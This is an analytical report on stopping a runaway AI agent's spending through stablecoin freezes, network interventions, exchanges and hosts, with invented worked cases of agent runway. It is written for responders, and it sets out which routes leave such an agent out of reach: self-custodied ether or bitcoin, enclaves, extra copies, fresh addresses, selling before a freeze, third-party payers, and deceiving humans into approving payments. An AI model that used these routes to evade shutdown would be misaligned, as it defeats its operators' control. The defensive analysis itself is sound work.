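Exclusion therefore has little effect until it is almost complete. Brownworth and colleagues cite an earlier study by Anton Wahrstätter and others that found the actual delay was a matter of seconds. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) explains that researchers now commonly use "censorship" to mean this kind of delay rather than permanent exclusion.

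Popular figures for "compliant" blocks can make the blockade look much tighter than it was. *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024) repeats a monitoring site's estimate that 79% of all Ethereum blocks were "OFAC compliant". At that share, the formula above gives an average wait of 57 seconds per transaction. The handbook's explanation is also wrong. It says the marketplace for blocks is compliant, but relays on that marketplace behaved very differently from one another.

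### How close Ethereum came to full exclusion

Brownworth and colleagues found that several large builders included Tornado Cash transactions until a district court sided with the Treasury on 17 August 2023. By the end of that month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks were leaving them out. Among the twelve large builders in the study, almost all the remaining transactions went through Titan Builder, which made about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks that year.

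The effect on the whole network was nevertheless small. Excluding Titan and another builder, Faith, the share of blocks with a Tornado Cash transaction fell by 0.79 percentage points after the ruling. With those two included, it fell by only 0.18 points, a change barely distinguishable from chance. Most of the transactions that other builders turned away ended up in someone else's block.

The researchers call this resistance fragile because it depended heavily on one company, Titan. If Titan had started excluding the transactions, they would have had to wait for a small builder or for a validator that assembled its own block. By the arithmetic above, even if those made up only 1% of blocks, the average delay would have been 20 minutes. That would have made the service less convenient, but it would not have stopped payments.

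Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions earned lower priority fees than other blocks, so Brownworth and colleagues think the builders who kept including these transactions had philosophical reasons. But a builder who adds a transaction gains its fee, however profitable the rest of the block is, so ordinary commercial motives could explain some of the inclusion.

Validators could also have excluded the transactions entirely by refusing to accept any block that contained them. That would have split the network, and the researchers saw no attempt at it. The two largest block proposers, which together proposed 40% of blocks, accepted blocks with Tornado Cash transactions throughout, while some smaller proposers never did.

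A responder gains almost nothing by asking block builders to leave out an agent's address. Even if builders of 89% of blocks agreed, the agent's transactions would be delayed by less than two minutes on average, and Tether took 37 minutes to freeze the USDT on Ethereum after the Binance theft. The option may also become weaker, because *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* proposes a mechanism under which a builder that persistently left transactions out would lose its entire reward for the block. This would make exclusion about ten times as expensive as under earlier proposals.

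Other blockchains could behave differently. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) reports that only approved builders can offer blocks to validators on BSC, the blockchain associated with Binance, and that these builders have a reason to avoid routing trades through addresses that a stablecoin issuer might freeze. A short list of approved builders is easier to contact and persuade than everyone who might build a block on Ethereum.

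### How far an AI agent resembles Tornado Cash

The closest parallel to the pools is an agent that runs and signs its own payments inside a secure enclave, with no stop command and no copy of the key outside. Like Tornado Cash's developers after 2020, the agent's developer would be unable to halt the payments even if a judge ordered it. Circle could freeze the agent's USDC, as it did with the USDC pool, but the agent could still spend its ether.

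The agent resembles the pools less when it comes to the machine it runs on. About 7,500 computers keep copies of Ethereum's ledger, including the pools' code, and the pools keep working as long as the network does. An enclave's owner can cut its power. Willett said the owner of a vending machine could do the same, but that nobody could do it to the pools. A court that followed *Van Loon* would therefore have little reason to treat the agent's server as something that can't be owned.

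The pools also have no bills to pay. Their users pay the network's fees, and the pools would still be there after a year without use. An agent has to pay for its computer by the month or hour, and unless it runs its own model it has to pay an AI company too. Each of these suppliers is a person or company that can receive an order. The Treasury's 2022 announcement forbade Americans to provide "funds, goods, or services" to Tornado Cash, but the pools needed none. If OFAC had legal grounds to impose the same ban on an agent's operator, American companies could not legally rent the agent a server or sell it access to a model.

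Tornado Cash lost nearly three quarters of its traffic even though nobody could change its central code. Pressure on websites and exchanges probably caused much of that loss. An AI agent relies on other companies far more than Tornado Cash's pools did, so the same pressure should hurt it more.

One willing builder was enough to keep Tornado Cash transactions moving, and an agent that can choose among many hosting companies may likewise need only one to keep running. The builders that refused transactions also knew exactly which addresses to refuse, whereas hosting companies may have no such list. Finding the agent's current host and getting it to act is therefore much more useful than asking hundreds of possible hosts to turn the agent away.

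Even an agent spread over several owners' enclaves, as the partnership between ElizaOS and Oasis might allow, would have to pay every owner, and it would stop when it ran out of money or when all the owners refused to run it. The Tornado Cash pools would keep running unless Ethereum failed.

Marino and Juels imagine an agent launching a pyramid scheme. That case is closer to Tornado Cash, because the agent's host could switch off the agent but not the scheme's contract. A responder who finds such a contract should treat it as a separate problem from the agent. If the contract holds stablecoins, the issuer can freeze them at its address. If it holds ether, responders can only warn people and ask websites and wallet companies to stop directing users to it.

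## Money no issuer can freeze, and where it can still be stopped

Unlike the Tornado Cash pools, an agent has expenses. If it holds bitcoin or ether, no issuer can block its payments, so stopping one requires somebody else to refuse the money, either on the network that records it or where the agent tries to spend it.

### How much of the market has an off switch

In early December 2026 the crypto market was worth about $1.98 trillion, and bitcoin made up 57.1% of it, according to the price ticker on CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Bitcoin's value in the table comes from those figures. The other coin values are the ticker's price multiplied by the approximate number of coins in existence, for ether and for BNB, the currency of the Binance-linked network BNB Chain (also called BSC). The stablecoin values are based on Tether's and Circle's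 own figures for the end of 2025, about $186 billion and $75 billion.

| What the agent holds | Rough market value | Who could stop one address from spending it |
|---|---|---|
| USDT and USDC | $261 billion | The issuer |
| Stablecoins run by contracts | On the order of $10 billion at the end of 2025 | Usually nobody; for some, a vote could add a freeze |
| BNB | $70 billion | The network's validators |
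| Ether | $190 billion | Nobody on Ethereum itself; a council on the Arbitrum network |
| Bitcoin | $1.13 trillion | Nobody, in practice |

If USDT and USDC have stayed about the same size, their issuers can freeze roughly an eighth of the market, while bitcoin and ether make up two thirds. Most of the rest is in thousands of smaller tokens, many with their own administrators. Privacy coins are harder to deal with than bitcoin because their ledgers hide balances, so a responder may not even learn how much the agent has.

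An agent's mix of assets may be very different from the market's, since x402 sales bring in USDC while gifts and mining usually bring in other assets.

Money that nobody can freeze can still lose value. Ether traded at $2,217 on 30 October, the price Daodu used, and at $1,579 on CoinLab's ticker five weeks later. An agent that set aside enough ether at the end of October for ten days of server rent would have had enough for about seven days by then.

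DAI is the best-known contract-run stablecoin. Borrowers create it by locking up other crypto as security, and its token contract has no blacklist, so nobody can freeze the DAI at a single address. But part of its backing has been USDC. In March 2023, USDC fell below 90 cents because a bank holding some of Circle's reserves failed, and DAI fell with it. Circle could freeze the USDC that backs DAI, but that would hurt every DAI holder at once and leave the agent's own DAI free to move.

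Sky, the organization behind DAI, launched a successor called USDS in 2024. The USDS code can be replaced by a vote, and Sky's founder said a freeze function might come later. A few smaller stablecoins are backed only by ether and have contracts that nobody can change. A responder who finds an unfamiliar stablecoin in an agent's wallet should therefore check what the token's current contract allows and who can change it.

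### When a network steps in

On Ethereum, builders who leave an address's payments out of their blocks only delay them, since one willing builder is enough to let a payment through. On some newer networks, validators with a minority of the coins pledged to secure the network can block an address completely. A transaction on Sui needs the approval of validators who hold about two thirds of the pledged coins, so those with just over a third can stop it. Sui's validators blocked addresses this way in May 2025, after thieves robbed the trading service Cetus. Particle.news' *Bybit Report Says 16 Blockchains Can Freeze Funds* puts the amount frozen at about $162 million. Sui's validators and coin holders then voted to move the money out of the thieves' addresses.

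Bybit (2025), an exchange that had lost a large sum in ether that could not be frozen, examined 166 blockchains with AI tools and manual review and found code for freezing funds in 16 of them. Another 19 could add it with minor changes, according to Protos' *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues*. Some of the 16 write the blacklist into the network's public software, some keep it in private settings files that validators load, and one uses a smart contract. ForkLog includes Oasis among the 16. Oasis's partnership with ElizaOS could let agents run inside sealed hardware, but the network's validators might be able to freeze money an agent kept there. The count doesn't show whether validators would use the code, and the AI-assisted search may have misread some of it.

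Interventions have needed very different amounts of agreement:

| Network and year | What happened | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, 2016 | A change to the ledger returned about 3.6 million stolen ether | Most of the network; those who refused kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic |
| VeChain, 2019 | Blacklisted addresses could no longer sign after a $6.6 million theft | The VeChain Foundation, with validators running its software |
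| BNB Chain, 2022 | The network halted for several hours after an attacker created about $570 million in BNB | A few dozen validators |
| Sui, 2025 | Validators ignored the thieves' transactions | Validators with more than a third of the pledged coins, then a wider vote to move the money |
| Arbitrum, April and October 2026 | A council moved stolen ether to a holding address | Nine of the council's twelve members |

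Ethereum's only rescue of this kind took about five weeks. That was fast enough because the contract the thief took the ether from also kept him from withdrawing it for several weeks. Ether in an ordinary wallet has no such delay, so a responder should not expect the network to rescue ether on Ethereum itself.

### Arbitrum's two interventions

Arbitrum is a faster network built on top of Ethereum. Ether on Arbitrum is backed by ether locked in contracts on Ethereum, and a Security Council can replace those contracts in an emergency.

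The council first used this power against a thief in April 2026, after TraderTraitor stole $292 million from the crypto service KelpDAO. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how, in a single operation, the council added a function that let it send a transaction as if from the thief's address, used the function to transfer 30,766 ether to another address, and then removed it. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the ether from that address.

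An issuer's freeze blocks an address, but the council only moved the money that was at this address at the time. Any money that arrived later could have left, so somebody would have had to keep watching the address.

The April intervention also succeeded partly through luck. The council froze the ether two or three days after the theft, which TRM Labs dates to 18 April, although one commenter on Arbitrum's forum praised it for acting "within hours". The ether was still there only because the thieves hadn't moved it, which TRM Labs finds almost inexplicable. When it was frozen, they immediately swapped about $175 million of the remaining ether into bitcoin, though they might have done so eventually anyway. Still, freezing part of an agent's money could prompt the agent or whoever controls it to move the rest. If the money is sitting still and the responder knows several of its addresses, it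 is worth getting every party ready and asking them to act at the same time. If the money is already moving, there is nothing to gain by waiting.

In October the council was much quicker, moving 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token, at 00:08 UTC on 30 October, four hours after the Binance theft began, according to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*. Returning the assets is slower. Binance asked for them on 5 November, and ARB holders had until 4 December to vote. The proposal had already passed its quorum of 150 million ARB, with 160.6 million in favour. Binance expected the transfer about 18 days after voting ended, and a court order could delay it further. By early December the ether had fallen in value from about $19 million to $13 million.

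Arbitrum's users mostly welcomed the April intervention but worried about what it implied. One pointed out that the council had moved ether without its holder's consent. Another, Robby Greenfield, wrote that the power to impersonate any address was not limited to recovering stolen money, and that nine people could use it. Several asked the council to publish the conditions under which it would act and say who may request action. One believed the authorities had requested the intervention, while another complained that nobody had disclosed whether they had.

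The council has published no conditions for intervening, so nobody can predict whether it would act against a runaway agent. Both interventions followed enormous thefts with an obvious victim. Binance also agreed to cover the legal costs of the council and two related organizations without limit, which the operator of a single agent could hardly do. Base, where many x402 payments settle, is also built on Ethereum and has replaceable contracts, so the people who control its upgrades probably have a similar power. None of these cases involved Base, so a responder would be asking those people for something new.

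### THORChain and the Bybit ether

THORChain is a network of independent operators whose software swaps one blockchain's currency for another's, such as ether for bitcoin. Its users do not open accounts or identify themselves. After TraderTraitor robbed Bybit in February 2025, THORChain became the best-known case of a network whose operators let stolen money through.

TRM Labs reports that the thieves got the money by tampering with the interface Bybit's staff used to approve transactions. BTC-ECHO's *Bybit Hack* reports that, within about two weeks, Bybit's chief executive said the thieves had turned 83% of the stolen ether into bitcoin, spread over 6,954 wallets. He said 72% of the stolen funds had gone through THORChain.

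He also said that 77% of the money was still traceable, 20% could no longer be traced and other companies had frozen 3%. The gap between 77% and 3% shows the central difficulty with native assets. Investigators could see where most of the money was, but they could not find anyone at those addresses with the power to freeze it.

THORChain's developers and operators have argued that the network has no central operator and cannot reject transactions. TRM Labs, which sells tracing tools to exchanges and the police, disputes this and cites statements by people in the project. ForkLog also lists THORChain among the networks that could quickly activate a freeze.

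An emergency pause in 2026 weakened the claim further. On 31 October, two days after the Binance theft, a brief reorganization of Ethereum's newest blocks led THORChain to refund a deposit of ten ether twice. According to The Block, this triggered the pause, which stopped everyone, including the Binance thieves, from swapping through most of the network. A day later, trading was still halted on 10 of its 13 connected blockchains. The pause showed that THORChain can be stopped for everyone at once. To refuse particular addresses, the operators would also have to agree on a list and keep it current. But they now have to argue that they should not refuse transactions, which is harder to defend than saying that they cannot.

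On the day of the pause, the FBI had urged THORChain's operators and other services to block transactions linked to the theft. Chad Barraford, THORChain's technical co-founder, replied that the operators "have zero information that isn't already public" and that investigators needed no subpoena to follow the money. He is right about the tracing. An analyst writing as SomaXBT could count 2,697 deposits by the thieves on one blockchain and the 190 addresses that received the proceeds. But Barraford did not say whether the operators would block the transactions, as the FBI had asked.

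People inside the project have disagreed with his view. BTC-ECHO reports that a prominent contributor known as TCB announced that he was resigning over the Bybit money. He argued that a network becomes a matter of national security once most of its transactions involve funds stolen by North Korea. He later said that the operators would vote on temporarily blocking ether transactions, but by then most of the stolen ether had already been converted to bitcoin. The operators also had a financial reason to keep processing the transactions. An analyst estimated that THORChain earned about $5.5 million in fees from the Bybit thieves when the project was close to insolvency.

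Other swap services do screen their users, with mixed results. One that the Binance thieves tried to use admitted that its screening was "built for normal flows" and had gaps when money moved quickly. A responder who asks such a service to block an agent's address should also ask whether the block covers money that first passes through a new address.

### Exchanges

An exchange that identifies its customers has more power over ether and bitcoin than anyone else discussed in this section. Once an agent deposits ether there, the exchange holds the key and can refuse to swap the ether or pay it out. Bybit's chief executive expected that the best chances to freeze the stolen money would come as it reached exchanges and private dealers.

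Exchanges can act only on addresses they know about, and they used to learn of them slowly. TRM Labs runs the Beacon Network, an alert system with more than 30 members, including Coinbase, Binance and Kraken. When an investigator flags an address, the system follows the money from it and warns every member that receives some, ideally before the customer can withdraw. TRM Labs claims that this cuts the delay from days to minutes, though it is describing its own product. The design suits cases involving an agent because the responder does not have to guess which exchange the agent will use. Somebody with access still has to flag the address, and the network was built to catch thieves, so an operator whose agent has merely escaped control may need the police or a member exchange to vouch for the request.

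Some exchanges have not checked who their customers are. BTC-ECHO reports that about 16% of the stolen Bybit money went through one of them, where the trail ended. On 30 April 2025 German authorities seized about $38 million in crypto from that exchange, which they accused of enabling anonymous trading. The Block's *The Daily* reports that the exchange was due to close the next day. A state can shut down such a business, but this seizure came more than two months after the theft, which would be far too late in an emergency.

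Even a careful exchange needs the responder's list of addresses to notice that a customer with a valid passport is depositing ether on an agent's behalf.

### Sellers and computing companies

An agent that holds only ether or bitcoin has to swap it for USDC to buy from most x402 sellers, which gives Circle a second chance to freeze the money. Sellers who accept bitcoin directly don't require this swap, and the most important of them for an agent are companies that rent out computers.

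The largest cloud companies normally bill a card or a bank account, so a bank has already identified somebody. Some smaller hosts accept crypto and ask new customers for anything from an email address to a passport. Molty21 rented a server with bitcoin, as described earlier, so an agent does not necessarily need a bank account to rent one.

A hosting company that accepted bitcoin can still switch off the server once it knows which server the agent is using. Bitcoin payments stay on a public ledger, so if a responder can recognize the company's address, the company can look up which customer it credited for the payment and which server that customer rents.

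An agent that has paid for a month of server time in advance can keep running for the rest of that month after its money is cut off. Switching off the server stops that copy immediately, but if the agent has copies elsewhere, it can keep paying for them with its unfrozen money.

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, regardless of how those customers pay. Under such a rule, a responder could ask the cloud company for the customer's name. The rule would not cover hosting companies in other countries, and the named customer could be someone whose account the agent had taken over.

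### What governments ask of self-custody

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires exchanges and wallet companies that hold crypto for others to identify their customers and pass sender and recipient details to each other. People who hold their own keys and pay one another directly have no such duty, although the FATF lets countries restrict what licensed companies may do with self-custody wallets. In its June 2025 update, the FATF rated only 40 of 138 jurisdictions as largely compliant with its standard, so the checks a responder depends on are weak or missing in much of the world.

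Since the end of 2024, the European Union has required exchanges to verify that a customer controls their self-custody wallet when the customer moves more than €1,000 between it and the exchange. An agent that only makes three-cent payments would never reach that threshold, but an operator who funded it with €2,000 from an exchange would leave a record linking a person to the wallet's address. From July 2027 the EU will also forbid crypto companies from keeping anonymous accounts or accounts that handle privacy coins.

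American policy has moved towards protecting self-custody. An executive order of January 2025 made it federal policy to protect citizens' and companies' ability to hold their own crypto. The GENIUS Act's rules on who may issue and offer stablecoins exempt direct transfers between "2 individuals" acting for themselves, and transactions through wallets that support an individual's own custody. An AI agent is not an individual in any ordinary legal sense, so it is unclear how far those exemptions cover payments an agent makes from its own wallet. The order's protection for companies may matter more, since it could cover a business that lets its agent hold a key.

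None of these rules gives a government a way to stop an ether payment between two self-custody wallets. Even after the largest crypto theft on record, the FBI could only publish addresses and urge services to refuse transactions with them.

### The case for self-custody

A company that can refuse to sign a dangerous agent's transactions can also refuse to sign an innocent person's. When the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, customers who had left their crypto there lost access to it, while those who had moved it to their own wallets did not. In February 2022, Canada's government used emergency powers to have banks freeze the accounts of people connected with protests, without court orders. The owners went days without access to their money, and a federal judge did not rule until January 2024 that the government's use of those powers had been unreasonable.

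Self-custody protects a holder from the wallet company but not from the issuer, so it gives less protection than its supporters sometimes suggest. The businesses whose wallets Circle froze in the sealed New York case could not move their USDC whether or not they held their own keys. Someone who wants protection from both has to hold a native asset and accept that its price may fall by a quarter or more in a few weeks.

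The argument is weaker for an AI agent than for a person. Someone locked out of their money may be unable to buy food or pay rent. When a wallet company wrongly blocks an agent, the harm falls on the operator, usually as lost business, which can often be fixed with compensation. Operators still have a reasonable complaint, because a company that depends on its agents could have all of them unable to pay if Circle suspended its agent platform.

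A rule that let people hold their own keys but required agents to use provider-held wallets would reflect that difference. It would be hard to enforce, because an address looks the same whoever holds the key. It could bind businesses that operate agents openly, but a thief or a careless operator could ignore it.

Marino and Juels propose requiring a second signature from a human, which avoids much of this conflict. An operator can set up a wallet that needs both the agent's signature and their own, and keep both keys off any company's servers. No company could then lock the operator out, and the agent could not spend anything without a person's approval. This gives no protection if the operator wants the agent to keep running, or if the agent obtains the operator's key. In either case the agent can keep spending its ether and bitcoin until an exchange, a seller or a host refuses to deal with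 it.

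## Three worked cases: judging whether an agent has been cut off

Blocking some of an agent's money leaves the question of how long it can carry on with the rest. The answer is its runway, the number of days for which it can keep paying its costs:

runway = spendable balance ÷ (daily cost − daily income)

The spendable balance includes only money the agent can still move, so it excludes frozen tokens. If the agent's income covers its costs, its runway is unlimited.

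In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a simpler break-even test, in which an agent is self-funding when its expected income covers the costs of running its AI model, outside tools, rented computers, blockchain fees and failed attempts. An agent that fails this test can still last for months on its savings, so a responder also needs to know its balance.

### What an agent's computing costs

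The biggest cost is usually the AI model. An agent can buy access to a company-hosted model, or rent a processor and run a downloaded model itself. Access can be cheap. Qu and colleagues cite a report from the AI company MiniMax that one of its models can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations.

Rental prices for processors are usually compared using Nvidia's H100. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) finds that most single H100s rent for $2 to $7 an hour and quotes a market median of $3.39. Narahari writes for Akash, which sells such rentals. The big cloud companies charge about $7 an hour or more per H100. *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (Laurent, 2026) lists a machine with eight H100s at $55.04 an hour from AWS, or $6.88 per H100, and $88.49 from Google Cloud, or about $11.06 per H100.

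| What the agent pays for | Per hour | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Model access, at MiniMax's figure | $1 | $24 |
| One H100, at the low end of the usual range | $2 | $48 |
| One H100, at the median | $3.39 | $81 |
| One H100, at the high end of the usual range | $7 | $168 |
| Eight H100s at AWS | $55.04 | $1,321 |

With $20,000, an agent could rent one H100 at the median price for 246 days, or the AWS machine for 15 days. A responder who knows an agent's exact balance but not what kind of machine it uses therefore knows little about how long the money will last.

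Prices also change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

The three agents below are invented, and so are two of the delays: two hours for a wallet company to respond to a request and a day for a hosting company to do the same.

### Agent A: $5,000 in a provider-held wallet

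Agent A works for a small business and has $5,000 in USDC in a wallet whose key a company holds. It earns nothing and spends $40 a day from the wallet, $24 on model access and the rest on data and tools, so the balance would last 125 days. The business pays for A's server by card, has capped spending from the wallet at $50 a day, and has $72 of prepaid credit with the model provider.

When A starts misbehaving, the business asks the wallet company to refuse all signatures, including the authorizations that x402 uses.

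| Step | Time | Money A can still spend | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone acts | | $5,000 | 125 days |
| Wallet company refuses to sign | 2 hours | None | 0 |
| Facilitators | About a minute for payments already signed, if they expire as quickly as the one in the x402 specification | None | 0 |
| Circle freezes the address | Optional | None | 0 |
| Model supplier cancels the credit | Unknown | None | 0 |
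| Business switches off the server | Minutes | None | 0 |

During the two hours, A would normally spend about $3. Even if it tried to send everything away, the cap would limit the loss to $50, or $100 if the cap reset during that time.

A's runway is zero after the first step, but it can use its model for three more days on the prepaid credit, from a server the business is still paying for. The business controls the server and should switch it off immediately, without waiting for the wallet company.

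This result depends on nobody having exported the key. If somebody has, A is in the same position as an agent that holds its own key, and the business needs a freeze from Circle.

### Agent B: its own key, stablecoins and ether

Agent B runs a downloaded model on a rented H100 and holds its own wallet key. The H100 costs $81 a day, and storage, data and fees bring the daily total to $100. The agent has $16,000 in USDC on Base and $4,000 in ether, and earns nothing, so it can run for 200 days at that rate. Its operator knows the wallet address but has lost access to the machine and has no copy of the key. The hosting company accepts both USDC and ether.

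The operator's first job is to stop any automatic payments into B's wallet. The Straits Times' *Over sleepless nights, Binance fought to contain hack* reports that Binance's own funds kept refilling the accounts the thieves were emptying.

| Step | Time | Money B can still spend | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone acts | | $20,000 | 200 days |
| Key holder | Nobody can refuse to sign | $20,000 | 200 days |
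| Facilitators refuse B's address | Each decides separately | $20,000 | 200 days |
| Circle freezes the USDC | About 40 minutes at the Binance pace, or weeks if Circle waits for a court | $4,000 | 40 days |
| Exchanges refuse B's ether | Only when B uses one | $4,000 | 40 days |
| Host switches off the machine | 1 day | $4,000 | 40 days, but B has nothing to run on |

Facilitators could stop B from buying data through x402, but data is a small part of its costs. B pays its host with an ordinary transfer, which doesn't go through a facilitator.

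If the host accepted only USDC, the freeze would be more effective, because B would have to swap its ether for new USDC, which Circle could also freeze.

The 40-day estimate is based on a steady ether price. Ether fell 20% between 30 October and 18 November, when The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026) listed it at $1,775. Another 20% fall would leave B with 32 days.

How much a late freeze matters depends on what B does in the meantime. If B just pays its bills in USDC, it spends $4 in an hour and $100 in a day. The delay matters much more if B starts selling its USDC for ether. The Binance thieves had sold roughly 30% of their USDT before Tether's freeze, which came within an hour of the theft. The last column of the next table assumes B sells 30% of its USDC in the first hour and all of it within a day.

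| When the freeze takes effect | B only pays its bills | B is also selling its USDC |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | $4,000 left, 40 days | $4,000 left, 40 days |
| After one hour | $4,000 left, 40 days | $8,800 left, 88 days |
| After one day | $4,000 left, 40 days | $19,900 left, 199 days |

The 30% is probably too low for an agent. The thieves had to sell tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas B could sell $16,000 in a single transaction. A freeze an hour after B decided to sell might therefore catch nothing. B could notice its accounts being cancelled one by one and sell, which is a good reason not to cancel them that way while Circle is still considering the request.

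Switching off the machine does most to stop B, even though it leaves the $4,000 untouched. To continue, B would need a copy of its model and key elsewhere, and another processor to run on. Renting one could be difficult when processors are scarce, as in early 2026, when SemiAnalysis found every type sold out for on-demand rental. Narahari's later article lists many on-demand prices, so renting one is probably easier now.

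### Agent C: only ether, and a profit

Agent C also holds its own key and runs on a rented H100 at a total cost of $100 a day. It has $10,000 in ether and no stablecoins. Its customers pay it $130 a day in ether for research reports, so it gains $30 a day and its runway has no limit. Nobody knows who set it up.

The first three steps have no effect on C because no company holds its key, its payments don't pass through x402 facilitators, and ether has no issuer. However quickly the responder takes these steps, C still has $10,000 and can keep paying its costs indefinitely.

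Exchanges and sellers come next, and C uses neither an exchange nor an x402 seller. Its customers are a better target, because its runway depends on them:

| Income after customers leave | Loss per day | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| $130 (none leave) | None | No limit |
| $97.50 (a quarter leave) | $2.50 | 4,000 days |
| $65 (half leave) | $35 | 286 days |
| $0 (all leave) | $100 | 100 days |

Persuading a quarter of C's customers to leave would cut its runway from unlimited to 4,000 days, or almost eleven years. Even if every customer left, C could keep running for more than three months. Warning customers is worthwhile because it protects them, but it is too slow for an emergency.

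Higher costs would also shorten C's runway. If its host turned it away and it had to pay AWS's price of $6.88 an hour, its daily cost would rise to about $184. It would then lose $54 a day and last about 186 days.

The remaining step is to find the server and get the host to switch it off, which would end both C's spending and its income if there is only one copy. A responder dealing with an agent like C should start there. C's payments on the public ledger may lead to the host, which can usually act under its own terms of service, whereas no court or agency has an obvious reason to order a freeze of C's money.

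If C has several copies, Qu and colleagues would consider it persistent once it sets up new copies faster than others can take them down. But each copy costs $100 a day, so three copies sharing the same $130 of daily income would lose $170 a day and use up the $10,000 in 59 days. Copies that each found their own customers would not have this problem.

Agents like C may still be rare, but a plan based on freezes fails completely against them. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence so far of agents supporting themselves for long. They mention one that earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, according to its builder's LinkedIn post. That is $29 a day, enough for MiniMax's cheap model but not for an H100. They also cite a 2025 test in which the best agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects. Newer models would probably do better, and Qu and colleagues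 argue that an agent needs to be profitable in only one narrow kind of work.

### Signs that it worked, and signs that it did not

Querying the token contract confirms only that an address is on the blacklist. Whether the agent has stopped paying for things is harder to establish, and most signs have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A transfer from the frozen address fails | The freeze works, and somebody with the key tried to spend | A spender the agent approved earlier tried to withdraw |
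| No transfers, successful or failed | The agent has stopped | It pays from another address |
| A new address starts paying the same sellers | The agent has moved | The seller has a new customer |
| The agent is still running after its money should have run out | Somebody else is paying | It had prepaid credit, or the cost estimate was too high |
| The old address's balance stays at zero | Nothing is coming in | Incoming money leaves at once |

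Facilitators simulate an x402 payment before submitting it, so a purchase that the freeze blocks usually never reaches the ledger. The absence of failed transfers therefore proves little about whether the agent has been cut off.

A responder can test whether a new address belongs to the agent by comparing its payments with the pattern of payments from the frozen address. Suppose B bought the same weather data every ten minutes and the same news feed every hour. If a new address starts buying both at the same intervals on the day of the freeze, it probably belongs to B. If it pays only one popular seller, it could belong to anyone. The sellers' logs may settle the question by showing whether the requests come from the same server.

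Bills that somebody else pays do not appear on the agent's address. Agent A's server was charged to the business's card. A donor or another agent could also pay, as Molty21 did when it rented a server for AuTomek. The responder should ask the host and the model supplier who paid the last bill, how, and when the next one is due, and keep checking until that date has passed.

The last row of the table comes from the Binance theft. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* reports, citing TRM Labs, that the thieves changed one of Binance's Ethereum wallets so that it automatically forwarded incoming funds to one of their addresses. A responder who looks only at balances could miss money that passes straight through, so responders also need to check the list of transfers.

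### Stopping one agent or stopping them all

When nobody knows an agent's address, a responder may be tempted to ask facilitators to stop every agent payment until somebody finds it. A comparison with an issuer's freeze shows how different the two measures are:

| | Freeze on one agent's address | Stop at every facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| What it catches | Stablecoins at that address, however the agent tries to spend them | x402 payments from every address, known or unknown |
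| What it misses | Ether, bitcoin and the agent's other addresses | Ordinary transfers, and x402 sellers that submit payments themselves |
| Whom it harms | The holder, if the address is wrong, and anyone who shares it | Everyone who buys or sells through x402 |
| Runway of agent B | 40 days | 200 days |
| Runway of agent C | No limit | No limit |

In the period Ling and colleagues studied, known facilitators on Base handled an average of about 490,000 payments a day. Most of these were operators paying themselves, and real outside sellers received perhaps $46,000 a day. A one-day stop would therefore cost sellers little in total, but buyers could not easily pay another way. OpenZeppelin cites Keyrock's finding that 76% of agent payments are below 30 cents, the smallest amount at which a card payment makes sense. An agent halfway through a task for its owner would have to wait or give up.

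A partial stop could be worse than none. If only Coinbase stopped, a runaway agent could look for sellers that use another facilitator, while customers who depend on Coinbase's would lose service. A blanket stop makes sense only if most facilitators join in, many agents are misbehaving at once, and those agents rely on x402 to pay. Even then, it gives time to identify addresses but leaves the agents' money in place.

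An intermediate measure would be to require a person's approval for payments. Marino and Juels suggest that platforms could demand proof of human approval for unusual transactions, such as a biometric check in a mobile app. In an emergency, a wallet company could require that check for every agent payment for a day. Honest operators would lose some time, and an agent without a cooperating human could not pay through that company. Marino and Juels warn that agents may deceive people into routinely approving payments. The check would also miss B and C, which sign their payments before any company sees them.

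### What must be in place beforehand

Contacts come first because they determine how quickly an issuer reacts. Taylor Monahan, a researcher at the nonprofit security group SEAL, contacted Tether at 4:38 p.m. New York time on the day of the Binance theft, according to The Straits Times. Tether's large freeze followed 23 minutes later, at 5:01, which supports its claim to have acted within half an hour of learning of the theft. Mint's *Behind the scenes of crypto’s biggest nightmare* reports that World Liberty Financial's technology chief had noticed the problem by 4:45, but the company did not freeze its first tokens until 6:10. It may have had less practice or wanted more certainty.

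Tether presumably knew who Monahan was, an advantage most operators lack. An operator writing to a general support address about a $16,000 agent should expect a much slower answer. It would help to find out in advance who handles urgent requests at each issuer, wallet company and host, what evidence they want, and whether they answer at weekends. An American operator should also know whom to call at the FBI or the Secret Service, since both can reach Tether directly.

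The legal basis takes longest to prepare. Even with a large law firm and billions of dollars at stake, Binance obtained its freezing order in Abu Dhabi 20 days after the theft. In that time, agent B would have spent $2,000 on ordinary bills and had ample time to convert the rest. An operator can shorten the wait by keeping documents that show who owns the money, what the agent may do with it, and who can declare it out of control, and by having a lawyer draft the application in advance.

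The Binance order also offers a model for dealing with addresses not yet found. InfoCity's *Binance получила постановление суда ADGM для содействия возврату активов* (2026) reproduces the company's announcement, which describes a "live list" of wallet addresses. Binance sends updates to the market as it finds more. Under such an order, the operator of an agent that kept changing addresses might not need to return to court for each new one. The announcement quotes Binance's lawyers, who have an interest in praising the order, and it is too early to tell how many freezes the list will produce.

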